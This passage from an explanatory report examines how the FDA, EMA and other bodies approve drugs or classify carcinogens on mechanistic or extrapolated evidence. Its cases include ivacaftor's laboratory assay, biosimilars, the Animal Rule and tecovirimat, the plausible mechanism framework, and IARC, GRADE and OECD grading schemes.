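The mutation counts as responsive if transport rises by at least 10 percentage points, so a rise from 12% to 25% would pass but a rise from 3% to 9% would not. Costa, Girotti and colleagues (2022) explain the threshold in their paper on access to these drugs, *The impact of FDA and EMA regulatory decision-making process on the access*. People whose mutations leave them with at least 10% of normal transport tend to have milder disease, with healthier pancreases and a slower loss of lung function. The threshold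 is therefore based on differences between patients, which support it better than a guess about cells would. But those people have had the extra transport since birth. Gaining it at 30, with damaged lungs, may not help as much, just as lowering Lp(a) late in life didn't bring the benefit of inheriting a low level.

In February 2016, the FDA turned down Vertex's application to extend Kalydeco (ivacaftor) to 23 mutations that leave the protein partly working. BioCentury's *FDA issues CRL for Kalydeco* reports that Vertex had submitted laboratory data and an exploratory trial in 24 patients, who had eight of the mutations between them. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *FDA Approves Ivacaftor for 23 Additional CFTR Mutations* (2017) reports that in May 2017 the agency approved 23 such mutations, found in more than 900 Americans, based on the assay, existing trials and the drug's safety record.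 It didn't approve another 26 mutations that had missed the threshold.

Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said that many of these groups were too small for a trial, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists. That explains why the agency wanted an alternative, but not why it trusted the assay. Durmowicz and colleagues (2018), who worked on the decision at the FDA, suggest the approach for diseases whose genetics and biology are well understood. Cystic fibrosis qualifies because a single faulty protein causes it, ivacaftor acts directly on that protein, and the assay measures the protein's main job. The assay could also be compared with trials. The table gives results from Costa and colleagues. Lung function here is the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the normal amount for someone of the same age, sex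 and height.

| Mutation | Drug | Gain in lung function over placebo, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| G551D, patients aged 12 and over | Ivacaftor | 10.6 |
| Other mutations that keep the channel shut | Ivacaftor | 10.7 |
| R117H | Ivacaftor | 2.1 (not significant) |
| One F508del and one that leaves some function | Ivacaftor | 4.7 |
| Two copies of F508del | Ivacaftor | 1.7 (not significant) |
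| Two copies of F508del | Ivacaftor with lumacaftor | 2.8 to 3.3 |

The assay correctly predicted one negative result. Ivacaftor restored less than 10% of normal transport with F508del, the most common mutation, and patients with two copies of it gained little. The assay predicted the size of a benefit much less well. Adding lumacaftor, which helps the protein reach the cell surface, restored about 25% of normal transport in the laboratory, yet patients gained only about 3 points. Passing the assay is therefore reasonable evidence that a drug will have some benefit, but not that the benefit will be large.

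The assay also can't test splice mutations, which disrupt how a patient's cells remove the non-coding stretches of the gene. The rat cells receive a copy with those stretches already removed, so the fault never arises. The FDA approved ivacaftor for five splice mutations in August 2017, after the trial in the fourth row of the table. This made more than 600 more Americans eligible, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *FDA Approves Ivacaftor for Five Splice Mutations* (2017).

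The EMA reviewed the same kind of laboratory data but wouldn't extend the drugs' use without clinical results. It also didn't approve ivacaftor alone for the patients in the fourth row, even though a trial had succeeded. Costa and colleagues suggest that this reflects the EMA's ties to European governments, which prefer clinical data when they decide what to pay for. As a result, European patients with rare mutations had to wait or go without, while American patients took a drug that nobody had tested in people with their mutations.

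### What happened to patients on ivacaftor

The FDA required Vertex to follow patients for three years. *Real-world impact of ivacaftor in people with cystic fibrosis and select ivacaftor-responsive mutations* (2024) uses the American patient registry to describe 1,004 people who had at least one of the 28 mutations added in 2017. Among the 613 who started treatment that year, lung function was 1.9 points higher in the first year of treatment than before it, and 1.8 points higher in the second. Across the whole group, flare-ups of lung disease fell from 0.41 to 0.24 per patient per year, and hospital stays from 0.45 to 0.28.

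These results are encouraging, but Shapiro notes in *Kalydeco effective for patients with certain mutations* that all the study's authors work for Vertex. The study also had no control group, which matters because doctors often start a new drug after a patient has had a bad year, and the next year is then likely to be better anyway. This is less of a concern than usual here because many patients probably started when the drug became available to them. Lung function in cystic fibrosis also tends to decline, so stable lung function over two years would itself be a good result.

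The gain was much smaller than the 10.6 points in the G551D trial. These patients had milder mutations and healthier lungs, so they had less room to improve. An Italian report in *Abstracts from the 25th Italian Congress of Cystic Fibrosis* fits that explanation. It describes 25 people with similar mutations but severe lung disease, whose lung function rose by 9.7 points after 24 weeks on ivacaftor. That study had no control group either, and most of the patients had splice mutations, which the assay can't test.

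Neither study can confirm the assay's results for each individual mutation. An average gain across 28 mutations could hide several for which the drug does nothing, much as vemurafenib's pooled response rate hid its failure in bowel cancer. The average also includes the five splice mutations, for which there was trial evidence.

### Biosimilars

Living cells make biological drugs, such as antibodies. A biosimilar is a close copy of one of these drugs, though never quite identical. Its maker compares the two molecules in the laboratory and has usually also run a trial against the original in one disease. Regulators can then approve the copy for the other diseases the original is approved to treat.

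CT-P13 is a copy of infliximab, an antibody that blocks an inflammatory protein called TNF. In a trial of 606 people with rheumatoid arthritis, about 60% responded to each drug. In 2013 the EMA approved CT-P13 for all of infliximab's uses, including Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Health Canada at first left out Crohn's disease because laboratory tests had shown a small difference in how the copy binds to certain immune cells, and infliximab might work partly through those cells in the gut. It added Crohn's disease in 2016. Ye and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial in 220 people with Crohn's disease. After six weeks, 69.4% had responded to CT-P13, compared with 74.3% on infliximab. The margin of error included a shortfall of up to 17 percentage points, so CT-P13 could be modestly less effective in Crohn's disease, but the trial rules out a failure like vemurafenib's.

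This extrapolation is easier than the others because trials had already shown that infliximab itself works in Crohn's disease. The only question was whether small differences between the molecules matter in that disease. In October 2025 the FDA proposed that most biosimilars could be approved without the comparative trial, based on laboratory analysis and blood levels of the drug.

### What the accepted cases have in common

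Regulators kept each of these claims narrow. The seizure guidance doesn't apply to other types of seizure, and the FDA named the mutations that ivacaftor could treat. According to BioCentury's *FDA expands Kalydeco label based on in vitro data*, the agency would consider the same approach only for drugs with good safety records that treat well-understood diseases. The FDA hasn't always kept to its own threshold, though. Costa and colleagues found that in 2020 it approved a related combination, tezacaftor with ivacaftor, for six mutations that hadn't responded in the laboratory.

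Researchers also measured a step between the drug and the outcome, either in the target population or in cells with that population's mutation. They measured the drug's level in the blood for seizures, chloride transport for ivacaftor, and the molecule's structure and binding for CT-P13. In each case, trials in a closely related group had already shown what happens to patients when that step goes as it should. With antiarrhythmic drugs, by contrast, doctors had measured the step (fewer extra heartbeats), but no trial in any group had linked it to survival. For antidepressants in children, there were plenty of adult trials but no useful step to measure.

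Some patients now depend on two extrapolations. FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2025) records that since 2023 babies with any responsive mutation have been able to take ivacaftor from the age of one month. For a baby with a rare mutation, regulators rely on the assay instead of a trial of that mutation, and on blood levels instead of a trial at that age. Each extrapolation is reasonable, but the chance that both hold is lower than the chance that either one does.

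Of the features these cases share, follow-up after approval is the least consistent. Vertex followed 86 children under two on ivacaftor in its latest study, and the FDA's reviewers found no new safety problems. But without a comparison group, the study couldn't show how much the drug helped. Companies that follow the seizure guidance must look for harm in children before approval, but they don't have to check afterwards that the drug prevents seizures.

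## When do regulators approve treatments without a conventional human trial of efficacy?

For seizure drugs, ivacaftor and biosimilars, regulators could build on trials in closely related groups of patients. Sometimes researchers can't run even those trials. They can't expose volunteers to anthrax to see whether a drug saves them, and they can't randomise patients if only one child is known to have a particular mutation. The FDA has special regulations for the first situation and, since February 2026, draft guidance for the second. In both situations, it relies more than usual on knowing how the disease and the treatment work, but it also asks for other evidence.

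### The Animal Rule

In May 2002 the FDA published regulations, known as the Animal Rule, that let it approve a product because it works in animals. The rule covers only serious or life-threatening conditions that result from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only if exposing volunteers would be unethical, studying people after an accident or attack hasn't been feasible, and no other route to approval is open. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists four conditions, all of which a product must meet:

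1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the product prevents or reduces it.
2. The product works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one. A single species is enough if it is a sufficiently well-characterised model.
3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
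4. Data from animals and people on how the body handles the product, and how the product acts on the body, allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

Understanding the mechanism is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The company must also test the product's safety in people, since animal tests can miss a danger, as they did with TGN1412. After approval, it must study whether the product benefits people if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical. It must also tell patients that the evidence of efficacy came only from animals.

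The second condition is subject to the extrapolator's circle, because researchers have to choose species that predict the human response, and for many of these threats they know that response only from accidents, past outbreaks and laboratory work. Requiring two species makes the prediction more reliable, but humans may still respond differently from both.

### Which products the FDA has approved this way

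The rule got off to a slow start. The FDA approved only two drugs under it in the first nine years, despite massive federal investment, according to Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*. The FDA now lists 17 products:

| Threat | Products and year of approval under the rule |
|---|---|
| Soman, a nerve agent | Pyridostigmine (2003) |
| Cyanide | Hydroxocobalamin (2006) |
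| Botulinum toxin | Botulism antitoxin (2013) |
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab (2012), anthrax immune globulin (2015), BioThrax vaccine (2015), obiltoxaximab (2016), Cyfendus vaccine (2023) |
| Plague | Levofloxacin (2012), ciprofloxacin (2015), moxifloxacin (2015) |
| Smallpox | Tecovirimat (2018), brincidofovir (2021) |
| Radiation | Filgrastim (2015), pegfilgrastim (2015), sargramostim (2018), romiplostim (2021) |

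Several of these products weren't new. Doctors already used the three plague antibiotics for other infections, and filgrastim to help cancer patients make white blood cells. BioThrax dates from the 1970s, and *First vaccine approval under the FDA Animal Rule* (Beasley, Brasel and Comer, 2016) describes how it became the first vaccine to gain a new use under the rule. The FDA had a good deal of human experience with such products, though little of it involved the threat in question.

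Attacks and accidents are rare, so there is little evidence of how well most of these products work in people for their approved purpose. The existing evidence is mixed. Borron and colleagues (2007) gave hydroxocobalamin to people who had inhaled smoke in fires, and 28 of the 42 with confirmed cyanide poisoning survived, but the study had no comparison group. Plague still occurs in Madagascar, where Randremanana and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in people with bubonic plague. Treatment failed in about 9% of those on ciprofloxacin alone and 8% of those who had injections of another antibiotic first. Ciprofloxacin clearly works, since bubonic plague kills roughly half of untreated patients.

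### Tecovirimat and mpox

Tecovirimat, which blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread through the body, did much worse. Smallpox no longer circulates, so the FDA based its approval on studies of animals infected with related viruses, and on human studies showing that people could safely reach blood levels at least as high as those that worked in the animals. The EMA approved the drug for both smallpox and mpox, a milder related disease. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, researchers could test tecovirimat in patients.

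*Tecovirimat for the treatment of mpox* (Zucker, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports the STOMP trial, which randomised 412 adults to tecovirimat or a placebo. The disease cleared up in 83% of those on tecovirimat and 84% of those on placebo, according to Offit's *Does tecovirimat treat mpox*. The PALM007 trial covered 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo with a more dangerous type of the virus. Scimex's *Mpox antiviral treatment tecovirimat does not speed up lesion healing* reports that their skin lesions healed in seven days on the drug and eight on placebo, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The review *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* notes that two more randomised trials also found no benefit. In March 2026 the EMA recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox.

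The most likely explanation is that patients got the drug too late. In one animal study, 83% of infected monkeys survived if treatment began four days after infection and 50% if it began after six days, while all the untreated monkeys died. Patients in the trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after their first symptoms, and they had been infected even earlier. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* by infecting 32 macaques and starting treatment at different times. Only two of the eight animals treated from day 2 developed lesions that progressed. Treatment from day 5, when lesions were just appearing, still reduced their number, but treatment from day 9 did little.

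This fits how the drug works, because stopping a virus from spreading is of little use once it has spread. But the drug's maker, SIGA Technologies, funded the study and helped design it, and the people counting lesions knew which animals had been treated. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in PALM007 the drug didn't help even patients who started it within seven days of their first lesions. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because some of those patients could have started six days after their lesions appeared, and in the macaques a delay of about four days was already too long. Early treatment also gave the macaques fewer lesions without making them heal any sooner, and a trial measuring healing time could miss that benefit. To settle the question, researchers would have to treat people soon after exposure.

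The EMA left the smallpox approval in place, on the grounds that smallpox takes a different course and doctors would use the drug in different circumstances. This is a little awkward, because the agency had accepted data from animals with mpox as evidence about people with smallpox, and data from people with mpox should be at least as informative. The best defence of the decision is that the trials didn't test the benefit seen in animals, which was survival after early treatment. Only about ten people died in PALM007, too few to show whether the drug saves lives. Still, the animal studies predicted the right dose but not what would happen to patients who came to a clinic a week into their illness. The Animal Rule's four conditions cover the choice of dose but not how soon patients will get the drug.

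### A gene editor made for one baby

The second situation became urgent with a baby known as KJ, born in the summer of 2024. The Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies to Treat Rare Diseases* describes the case. Within two days of birth, KJ was lethargic and struggling to breathe, and tests showed high levels of ammonia. The cause was CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver lacks an enzyme needed to remove ammonia. It affects about one person in 1.3 million, and only half of babies born with it survive early infancy.

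Researchers spent about six months making a gene editor to correct KJ's mutation. One part changes the DNA, and another, a short strand called a guide RNA, leads it to the right place. In mice with the disease, the editor edited 42% of liver cells. The FDA took one week to allow the treatment. Musunuru and colleagues (2025) reported that afterwards KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of a drug that removes ammonia. Doctors did not take a liver biopsy because it would have been risky, so nobody knows how many of his liver cells the editor corrected.

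In a November 2025 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for treatments like this one. They identified five features of KJ's case. The agency built its draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, around those features and released it on 23 February 2026.

| Element of the framework | KJ's case |
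|---|---|
| A specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease | A mutation in the gene for CPS1 |
| A treatment aimed at that abnormality or its immediate effects | An editor that corrects the mutation |
| A well-characterised course of the disease without treatment | Half of affected babies die early |
| Confirmation that the treatment hit its target | Edited liver cells in mice, but no direct measurement in KJ |
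| Improvement in patients' health or in the course of the disease | More protein, less medicine |

### What the FDA still asks for

The draft doesn't change the legal standard for approval. A company must still provide "substantial evidence" that its treatment works, and the FDA expects this to come from one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. That study will usually be the first in people. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies could therefore skip some of the earlier trials they would normally need, and that the draft changes how the FDA judges whether the evidence is good enough.

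A plausible mechanism is only part of that evidence. Before treating anyone, the company must show that the mutation plays a causal role in the patient's disease and that the treatment can reach its target in cells or animals. The draft calls it "likely essential" to measure during the study whether the treatment hit its target in patients, or at least its direct effects, although laboratory results can also count as confirmatory evidence. Patients must also improve in a way that the usual course of the disease can't explain. For accelerated approval, a biomarker that is reasonably likely to predict such an improvement can substitute for it, but the company must then confirm the benefit.

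Without a control group, researchers can easily mistake a natural recovery for a treatment's effect. The FDA therefore wants companies to start recording a patient's condition as soon as they identify the patient, while they are still making the treatment. They can then compare the patient's progress after treatment with that earlier period and with records of untreated patients.

How convincing the comparison is depends on the disease. Suppose half of untreated babies survive. One treated baby who survives shows almost nothing, but if $n$ treated babies all survive, the probability of that happening without any effect is

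$$0.5^n$$

which for five babies is about 3%. At one case in 1.3 million births, about three babies with CPS1 deficiency are born in the United States each year, so it would take nearly two years to find five. The calculation also assumes that the old records describe today's patients. If better care had raised untreated survival to 80%, all five would survive about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) even if the treatment did nothing. A comment from ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study drugs' effects in large populations, asks the FDA to specify that the records be contemporary. Survival is a blunt measure, though, and a child who regains an ability that untreated patients never regain is much stronger evidence.

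### From one mutation to another

Different families with the same genetic disease often have different mutations in the same gene. Prasad and Makary imagined a disease with 150 mutations that might need 150 treatments. Running a separate study for each would be hopeless, but an editor's parts are interchangeable, so the FDA proposes a shortcut:

1. The company studies its editor in patients with a defined set of mutations in one gene and wins approval.
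2. For another mutation in that gene, it swaps the guide RNA and corrects the gene in the same way, for example back to the normal sequence.
3. It tests the new version in the laboratory to check that it edits the new target.
4. It looks for edits at unintended places in the genome.
5. The FDA can then add the new version to the approval, although nobody with that mutation was in the study.

The framework relies most heavily on mechanism here, although the outcomes of other patients still matter. The reasoning closely resembles that behind the laboratory test for ivacaftor. It is stronger in one way, because ivacaftor acts on a faulty protein that differs between mutations, whereas a corrected gene is the same normal gene whatever the original mutation.

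The argument is weaker for safety. A new guide RNA can lead the editor to different unintended sites, so the company can't assume a new version is safe because the first one was, and has to repeat the fourth step each time. The new version may also edit fewer cells in a living liver than it did in a dish. The FDA expects to require companies to keep collecting safety data after approval, and may also ask for efficacy data if the benefit could fade.

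### Objections to the framework

Few critics object to treating babies like KJ this way, but the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch worries about what comes next. Her main example, as reported by the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society, is four drugs from the company Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. All four have a plausible mechanism, but Lynch says none has shown a clinical benefit in trials, and a recent trial of two of them found little difference from placebo. The FDA had first approved them because patients' muscles made more of the protein they lack, or a shortened form of it. Hitting the target was not enough, so the framework's fifth element is needed too.

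Lynch also fears that an exception will become the norm. In 1992 the FDA dismissed the same concern about accelerated approval, which it designed for people dying of AIDS. Nearly a third of cancer drugs now reach the market through accelerated approval, and many have never been shown to lengthen lives. Lynch criticizes the FDA for announcing a major policy change in a journal article before asking for comments, and for not making clear in the article whether a treatment needs all five features.

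Timothy Yu and colleagues, who include two of the leaders of KJ's treatment and the former FDA official Janet Woodcock, defended the proposal as urgently needed. They would reserve it for cases with compelling genetic evidence that a treatment can correct the cause of the disease. They also want every company that uses it to submit its results to a central database. This would help because failures of single-patient treatments may go unreported while successes make the news.

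The draft guidance answers some of the criticism by requiring companies to explain why they can't run a randomised trial and to show that the mutation is unique to the patient or patients. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Lynch and Steven Joffe support the goal and think the framework suits treatments for one or a few patients. But they note that FDA officials keep describing a broader pathway. Prasad and Makary had written that the pathway would also be open to common diseases with unmet need, and Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency had deliberately not limited it to ultra-rare ones.

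This is the most important objection. The framework is reasonable because these patients would usually have no trial otherwise. Common diseases have enough patients for a randomised trial, and torcetrapib and the antiarrhythmic drugs show that a treatment for a common disease can hit its target and still harm patients. Ropes & Gray also find it unclear which common diseases could qualify.

Companies, by contrast, worry that the FDA won't be as flexible as it promises. In the year before the draft came out, the agency turned down several treatments for rare diseases whose makers had relied on comparisons with untreated patients, and asked for traditional randomised trials instead.

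### Where things stood in late 2026

In June 2026 the FDA still listed the February guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", and it is unclear whether the agency has finalised it since. Prasad's departure had been announced in March, and by August Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner in place of Makary.

The new leadership has continued in the same direction. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency said it would "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, with more flexible reviews. On 27 October it proposed guidance on gene therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease. *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes this as building on the earlier moves to speed up personalised treatments. The proposal takes the FDA further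 towards cases like the 150 mutations, where most patients will depend on results from people whose mutations differ from their own.

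## How is evidence about mechanisms graded?

The FDA and the EMA drew different conclusions from the same kind of laboratory data on ivacaftor. Several organisations have published schemes for grading evidence to make such judgements more consistent. The schemes differ in what they grade and in what a favourable grade allows.

| Scheme | What assessors grade | What the grade can allow |
|---|---|---|
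| Oxford levels | The type of study behind a claim | A doctor can find the best available evidence quickly |
| GRADE | How certain the evidence makes an estimated effect | A guideline panel can recommend a treatment strongly |
| EBM+ | Evidence of a correlation and of a mechanism, separately | Reviewers can treat a causal claim as established |
| IARC | Whether a substance can cause cancer in people | IARC can classify it as a cause, sometimes without conclusive human studies |
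| WHO/IPCS | Whether a mechanism in animals also operates in people | Regulators can disregard a tumour that occurs only in animals |
| OECD | Whether one event in the body leads to the next | Regulators can accept a test of an early event instead of an animal experiment |

### Oxford levels and GRADE

*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, 2011) ranks types of study for seven clinical questions. For whether a treatment helps, its five levels follow the usual hierarchy, with "mechanism-based reasoning" at level 5, the lowest. Assessors can lower the level if the studies are poor and raise it if the effect is large, but they can't raise it because a mechanism is well supported. Spock's advice about sleeping babies and the argument for treating goitre with radiotherapy would both be level 5, although clinical studies had already confirmed most of the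 goitre argument.

The levels are meant as a quick guide and deliberately make no definitive recommendations, as Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011) explain in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)*. But Clarke and colleagues complain that reviewers tend to ignore the lowest level altogether once they have a trial.

GRADE, which many guideline panels use, rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start high and observational studies start low. In the 2009 version that Clarke and colleagues reproduce, any other evidence starts very low. Panels then adjust the rating. Mechanisms matter mainly when panels consider indirectness, meaning that the people, treatment or outcome in the studies differ from those the panel cares about. For instance, a trial showing that encainide suppresses extra heartbeats would be only indirect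 evidence that it saves lives.

The GRADE group advises panels not to lower a rating because the patients differ from those in the trials, unless they have a compelling reason to think that biological differences would substantially change the effect. Evidence from animals generally drops two levels. Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, think both rules are too lenient and want positive evidence that the mechanisms are similar before anyone extrapolates.

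Assuming similarity by default is risky, because a panel following GRADE could have applied the benoxaprofen trial results to elderly patients unless somebody considered their livers. But requiring a review of mechanisms for every patient who would have been excluded from the trials would make doctors wait in well over half of cases. It seems more workable to assume similarity between groups of people while actively looking for reasons to doubt it. Core GRADE, a simplified version that Guyatt and colleagues published in 2025, still deals with such differences under indirectness and gives mechanisms no rating of their own.

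### The EBM+ procedure

EBM+ is the practical programme that grew out of the Russo–Williamson thesis. Reviewers following Parkkinen and colleagues go through these steps:

1. They state a specific hypothesis about how the treatment produces the outcome.
2. They turn it into questions and search the literature. This is harder than searching for trials, because databases index laboratory studies less systematically.
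3. They rate the evidence for each part of the mechanism. It is better if researchers used well-understood methods, confirmed the result by an independent method, knew how their animals or cells differ from people, and saw the mechanism work in many settings.
4. They judge whether some mechanism can account for the whole effect, allowing for others that might counteract it. Good trials count as evidence here too.
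5. They rate the evidence of correlation, then give the causal claim the lower of the two ratings.

The ratings in the last two steps are called statuses. A status depends on how confident the evidence should make reviewers and on the quality of that evidence. The quality is high if further research would be very unlikely to change their confidence much.

| Status | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Established | High-quality evidence justifies high confidence that the claim is true |
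| Provisionally established | Moderate-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
| Arguable | Evidence of at least moderate quality makes the claim significantly more likely true than false, or low-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
| Speculative | None of the other descriptions fits |
| Arguably false | As for "arguable", but against the claim |
| Provisionally ruled out | Moderate-quality evidence justifies high confidence that the claim is false |
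| Ruled out | High-quality evidence justifies high confidence that the claim is false |

The scheme gives sensible results in familiar cases. Before CAST, it would have graded the claim that antiarrhythmic drugs saved lives as speculative at best. It rules out the claim that retroactive prayer shortens fevers, because it rules out any mechanism by which that could happen.

Taking the lower status is generous, though, because two claims can be less likely to both be true than either is alone. If the claims about the correlation and the mechanism are each 70% likely, the chance that both are true is somewhere between 40% and 70%, and the rule in effect uses 70%. That is reasonable when the same good trials support both claims, but too optimistic when the evidence for each is weak and comes from unrelated studies.

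A separate table covers extrapolation from a study population to a target population. If both the effect in the study population and the similarity of mechanisms in the target population are established, a claim about the target can go from speculative to established without a trial there. If the similarity is only provisionally established, the claim becomes arguable. If similarity is ruled out, the claim keeps the status it had from evidence in the target population alone.

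Parkkinen and colleagues illustrate this with ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure by blocking a chain of reactions that starts with the enzyme renin. People of African Caribbean descent tend to have low renin activity, so the drugs have less to block. Parkkinen and colleagues therefore count similarity between white and African Caribbean patients as ruled out, and note that doctors are advised to use another class of drug. The difference in renin activity is a good reason to prefer the other class, but "ruled out" is a blunt way to describe groups that differ on average. Renin varies a lot within both groups, and ACE inhibitors do lower blood pressure in many African Caribbean patients. Reviewers can use the seven statuses to show how sure they are of a claim, but not to show how similar two groups are.

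### IARC and the ten key characteristics

IARC can't rely on randomised trials of suspected carcinogens, so it gives mechanisms a larger role. The current rules, which IARC (2019) set out in the Preamble to its Monographs, have assessors grade three kinds of evidence separately: cancer in people, cancer in animals, and mechanisms. For the third, they look for ten "key characteristics" that known human carcinogens often have. A substance may:

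- react readily with molecules such as DNA, or turn into something that does
- damage genes
- interfere with DNA repair or make the genome unstable
- change how genes are switched on and off
- cause oxidative stress (damage by reactive molecules)
- cause chronic inflammation
- suppress the immune system
- act on or through receptors, such as those for hormones
- make cells immortal
- alter how cells multiply, die or get nutrients

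Mechanistic evidence is "strong" if results from several experimental systems agree and fit together. The conclusions it can support depend largely on whether it comes from people. The table covers the main cases in which studies of cancer in people are inconclusive or missing.

| Strong mechanistic evidence | Other evidence needed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Key characteristics in exposed people | Sufficient evidence of cancer in animals | Group 1: causes cancer in people |
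| Key characteristics in human cells or tissues | Sufficient evidence of cancer in animals | Group 2A: probably does |
| Key characteristics in any system | Limited evidence of cancer in people | Group 2A |
| Key characteristics in laboratory animals or cells | None | Group 2B: possibly does |
| The mechanism behind the animal tumours doesn't operate in people | No other support for a higher group | Group 3: not classifiable |

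In June 2026 an IARC working group used the fourth row for dibutyl phthalate, a chemical that softens plastic. IARC (2026) reports that the evidence in people was inadequate and rats developed only benign tumours. But the chemical had five of the ten characteristics in experimental systems, so the working group put it in Group 2B. Laboratory findings seldom get a substance into Group 1. In its July newsletter, IARC (2026) says that 24 agents have entered Group 1 since a review in 2008–2009, and that studies of exposed people provided key evidence for most of them. Some of those studies measured cancer and others mechanistic changes.

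### Are the key characteristics too easy to meet?

IARC compiled the list from substances already known to cause cancer, so it doesn't show how often other substances have the same characteristics. If substances that don't cause cancer have them nearly as often, finding them in a new substance is only weak evidence that it causes cancer, as with the cancer tests in rats. The Preamble tells assessors to be cautious about oxidative stress on its own for this reason. The American Chemistry Council, an industry body, objects that other characteristics need the same warning and that IARC uses activity in laboratory assays to justify higher classifications.

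Becker and colleagues tested the idea in 2017. They checked whether automated assays for seven of the characteristics could separate carcinogens from other chemicals, using chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already classified. The assays did no better than chance, alone or combined. Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, and the test was narrower than IARC's procedure, because under the Preamble automated assays count only as supporting evidence. The result is a good reason not to classify chemicals from such assays alone. It doesn't show that experts reading the full literature do equally badly, but IARC's defenders would need a similar test of the experts to show that the experts do better.

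A Group 2B classification means only that a substance might be able to cause cancer at some dose. IARC leaves it to others to estimate the size of the risk.

### Modes of action and adverse outcome pathways

The key characteristics don't describe a route from exposure to cancer. Two other schemes require one. The first comes from the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), led by the World Health Organization. Assessors break a mechanism in animals, which they call a mode of action, into key events: measurable steps that are necessary for the tumour. As Boobis and colleagues set out in 2006, they then ask three questions:

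1. Is the evidence good enough to establish this mode of action in animals?
2. If so, can they reasonably exclude it in people because of a difference in kind, such as a missing protein?
3. If not, can they exclude it because of a difference in degree, such as a much weaker response?

If they can't rule it out, they assume that the animal tumour is relevant to people. This is close to Steel's method of comparing the stages where two species might differ, with a cautious default when the comparison is inconclusive.

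The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a programme on adverse outcome pathways. Each pathway is a chain of events from a first molecular change to some harm, and it applies to any chemical that sets off the first event. Besides asking whether each link makes biological sense, assessors apply two tests:

- **Essentiality.** If researchers block one event, the later ones should stop or become weaker.
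- **Fit with the data.** An earlier event should happen sooner than a later one, at the same dose or a lower one, and in at least as many animals.

The best-known success is testing for skin allergy. A chemical binds to proteins in the skin, which activates skin cells and then immune cells, and eventually T cells multiply. Since 2021 an OECD guideline has let companies test the first three events without animals and classify a chemical by the result that two of the tests agree on. The OECD accepted this because the combined tests had predicted reactions in people at least as well as the standard mouse test did. Regulators relied on this record of correct predictions as well as on the pathway. A 2025 revision added a method for estimating how potent an allergen is.

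### D-limonene and the male rat's kidney

D-limonene gives orange peel its smell. In a US government study published in 1990, 8 of 50 male rats on a low dose and 11 of 50 on a high dose developed kidney tumours, compared with none of the 50 untreated males. Female rats didn't develop them, and neither did mice of either sex.

Male rats make large amounts of a protein called α2u-globulin, which passes into the kidney. A breakdown product of d-limonene attaches to it and makes the protein hard for kidney cells to digest. The protein builds up and kills cells. The surviving cells divide more often to replace them, which gives tumours more chances to start. People don't make this protein, and their related proteins don't seem to bind the chemical in the same way.

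To test whether the protein was essential, Dietrich and Swenberg (1991) used a strain of rat whose males don't make it. They gave the animals a known carcinogen and then d-limonene. The d-limonene promoted kidney tumours in ordinary males but not in the males without the protein.

IARC had experts draw up seven criteria for arguments of this kind. Among other things, the chemical must not damage genes, the tumours must occur only in male rats, and researchers must identify the protein that builds up. In 1998 a working group accepted that d-limonene causes cancer in animals but judged the mechanism irrelevant to people, so it put the chemical in Group 3. Under the current Preamble, such arguments apply only to the tumour sites that the mechanism explains. If d-limonene had also caused liver tumours in mice, the argument about kidneys wouldn't have applied to them.

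Doi and colleagues (2007) compared several chemicals that cause this kind of kidney damage and found that the amount of protein build-up in short studies poorly predicted how many tumours appeared later. Something besides the protein must therefore affect the number of tumours. This weakens the explanation of how the damage leads to cancer, but not the finding that males without the protein were spared.

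### DEHP

DEHP is another plastic softener, found in flooring, medical tubing and blood bags. It causes liver tumours in rats and mice, and in 1987 IARC put it in Group 2B. By 2000 many toxicologists thought the tumours occurred because DEHP activates PPARα, a receptor that controls genes for breaking down fat. Rodents' liver cells respond by multiplying and making more peroxisomes, small compartments that break down fats. Human liver cells exposed to DEHP in the laboratory had not made more peroxisomes, and neither had the livers of exposed monkeys.

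IARC's *Some Industrial Chemicals* reports that the working group moved DEHP down to Group 3 under new criteria for chemicals that act in this way. Manufacturers welcomed the decision, according to edie's *phthalate declassified as carcinogen but reproductive worries remain*.

The gap in this argument is easier to see now. People have PPARα too, so the difference from rodents was one of degree. The main evidence that the receptor was essential also came from a different chemical, so applying it to DEHP was an extrapolation. In 1997, Peters and colleagues gave a powerful PPARα activator to normal mice and to mice without the receptor. All the normal mice got liver tumours, and none of the others did.

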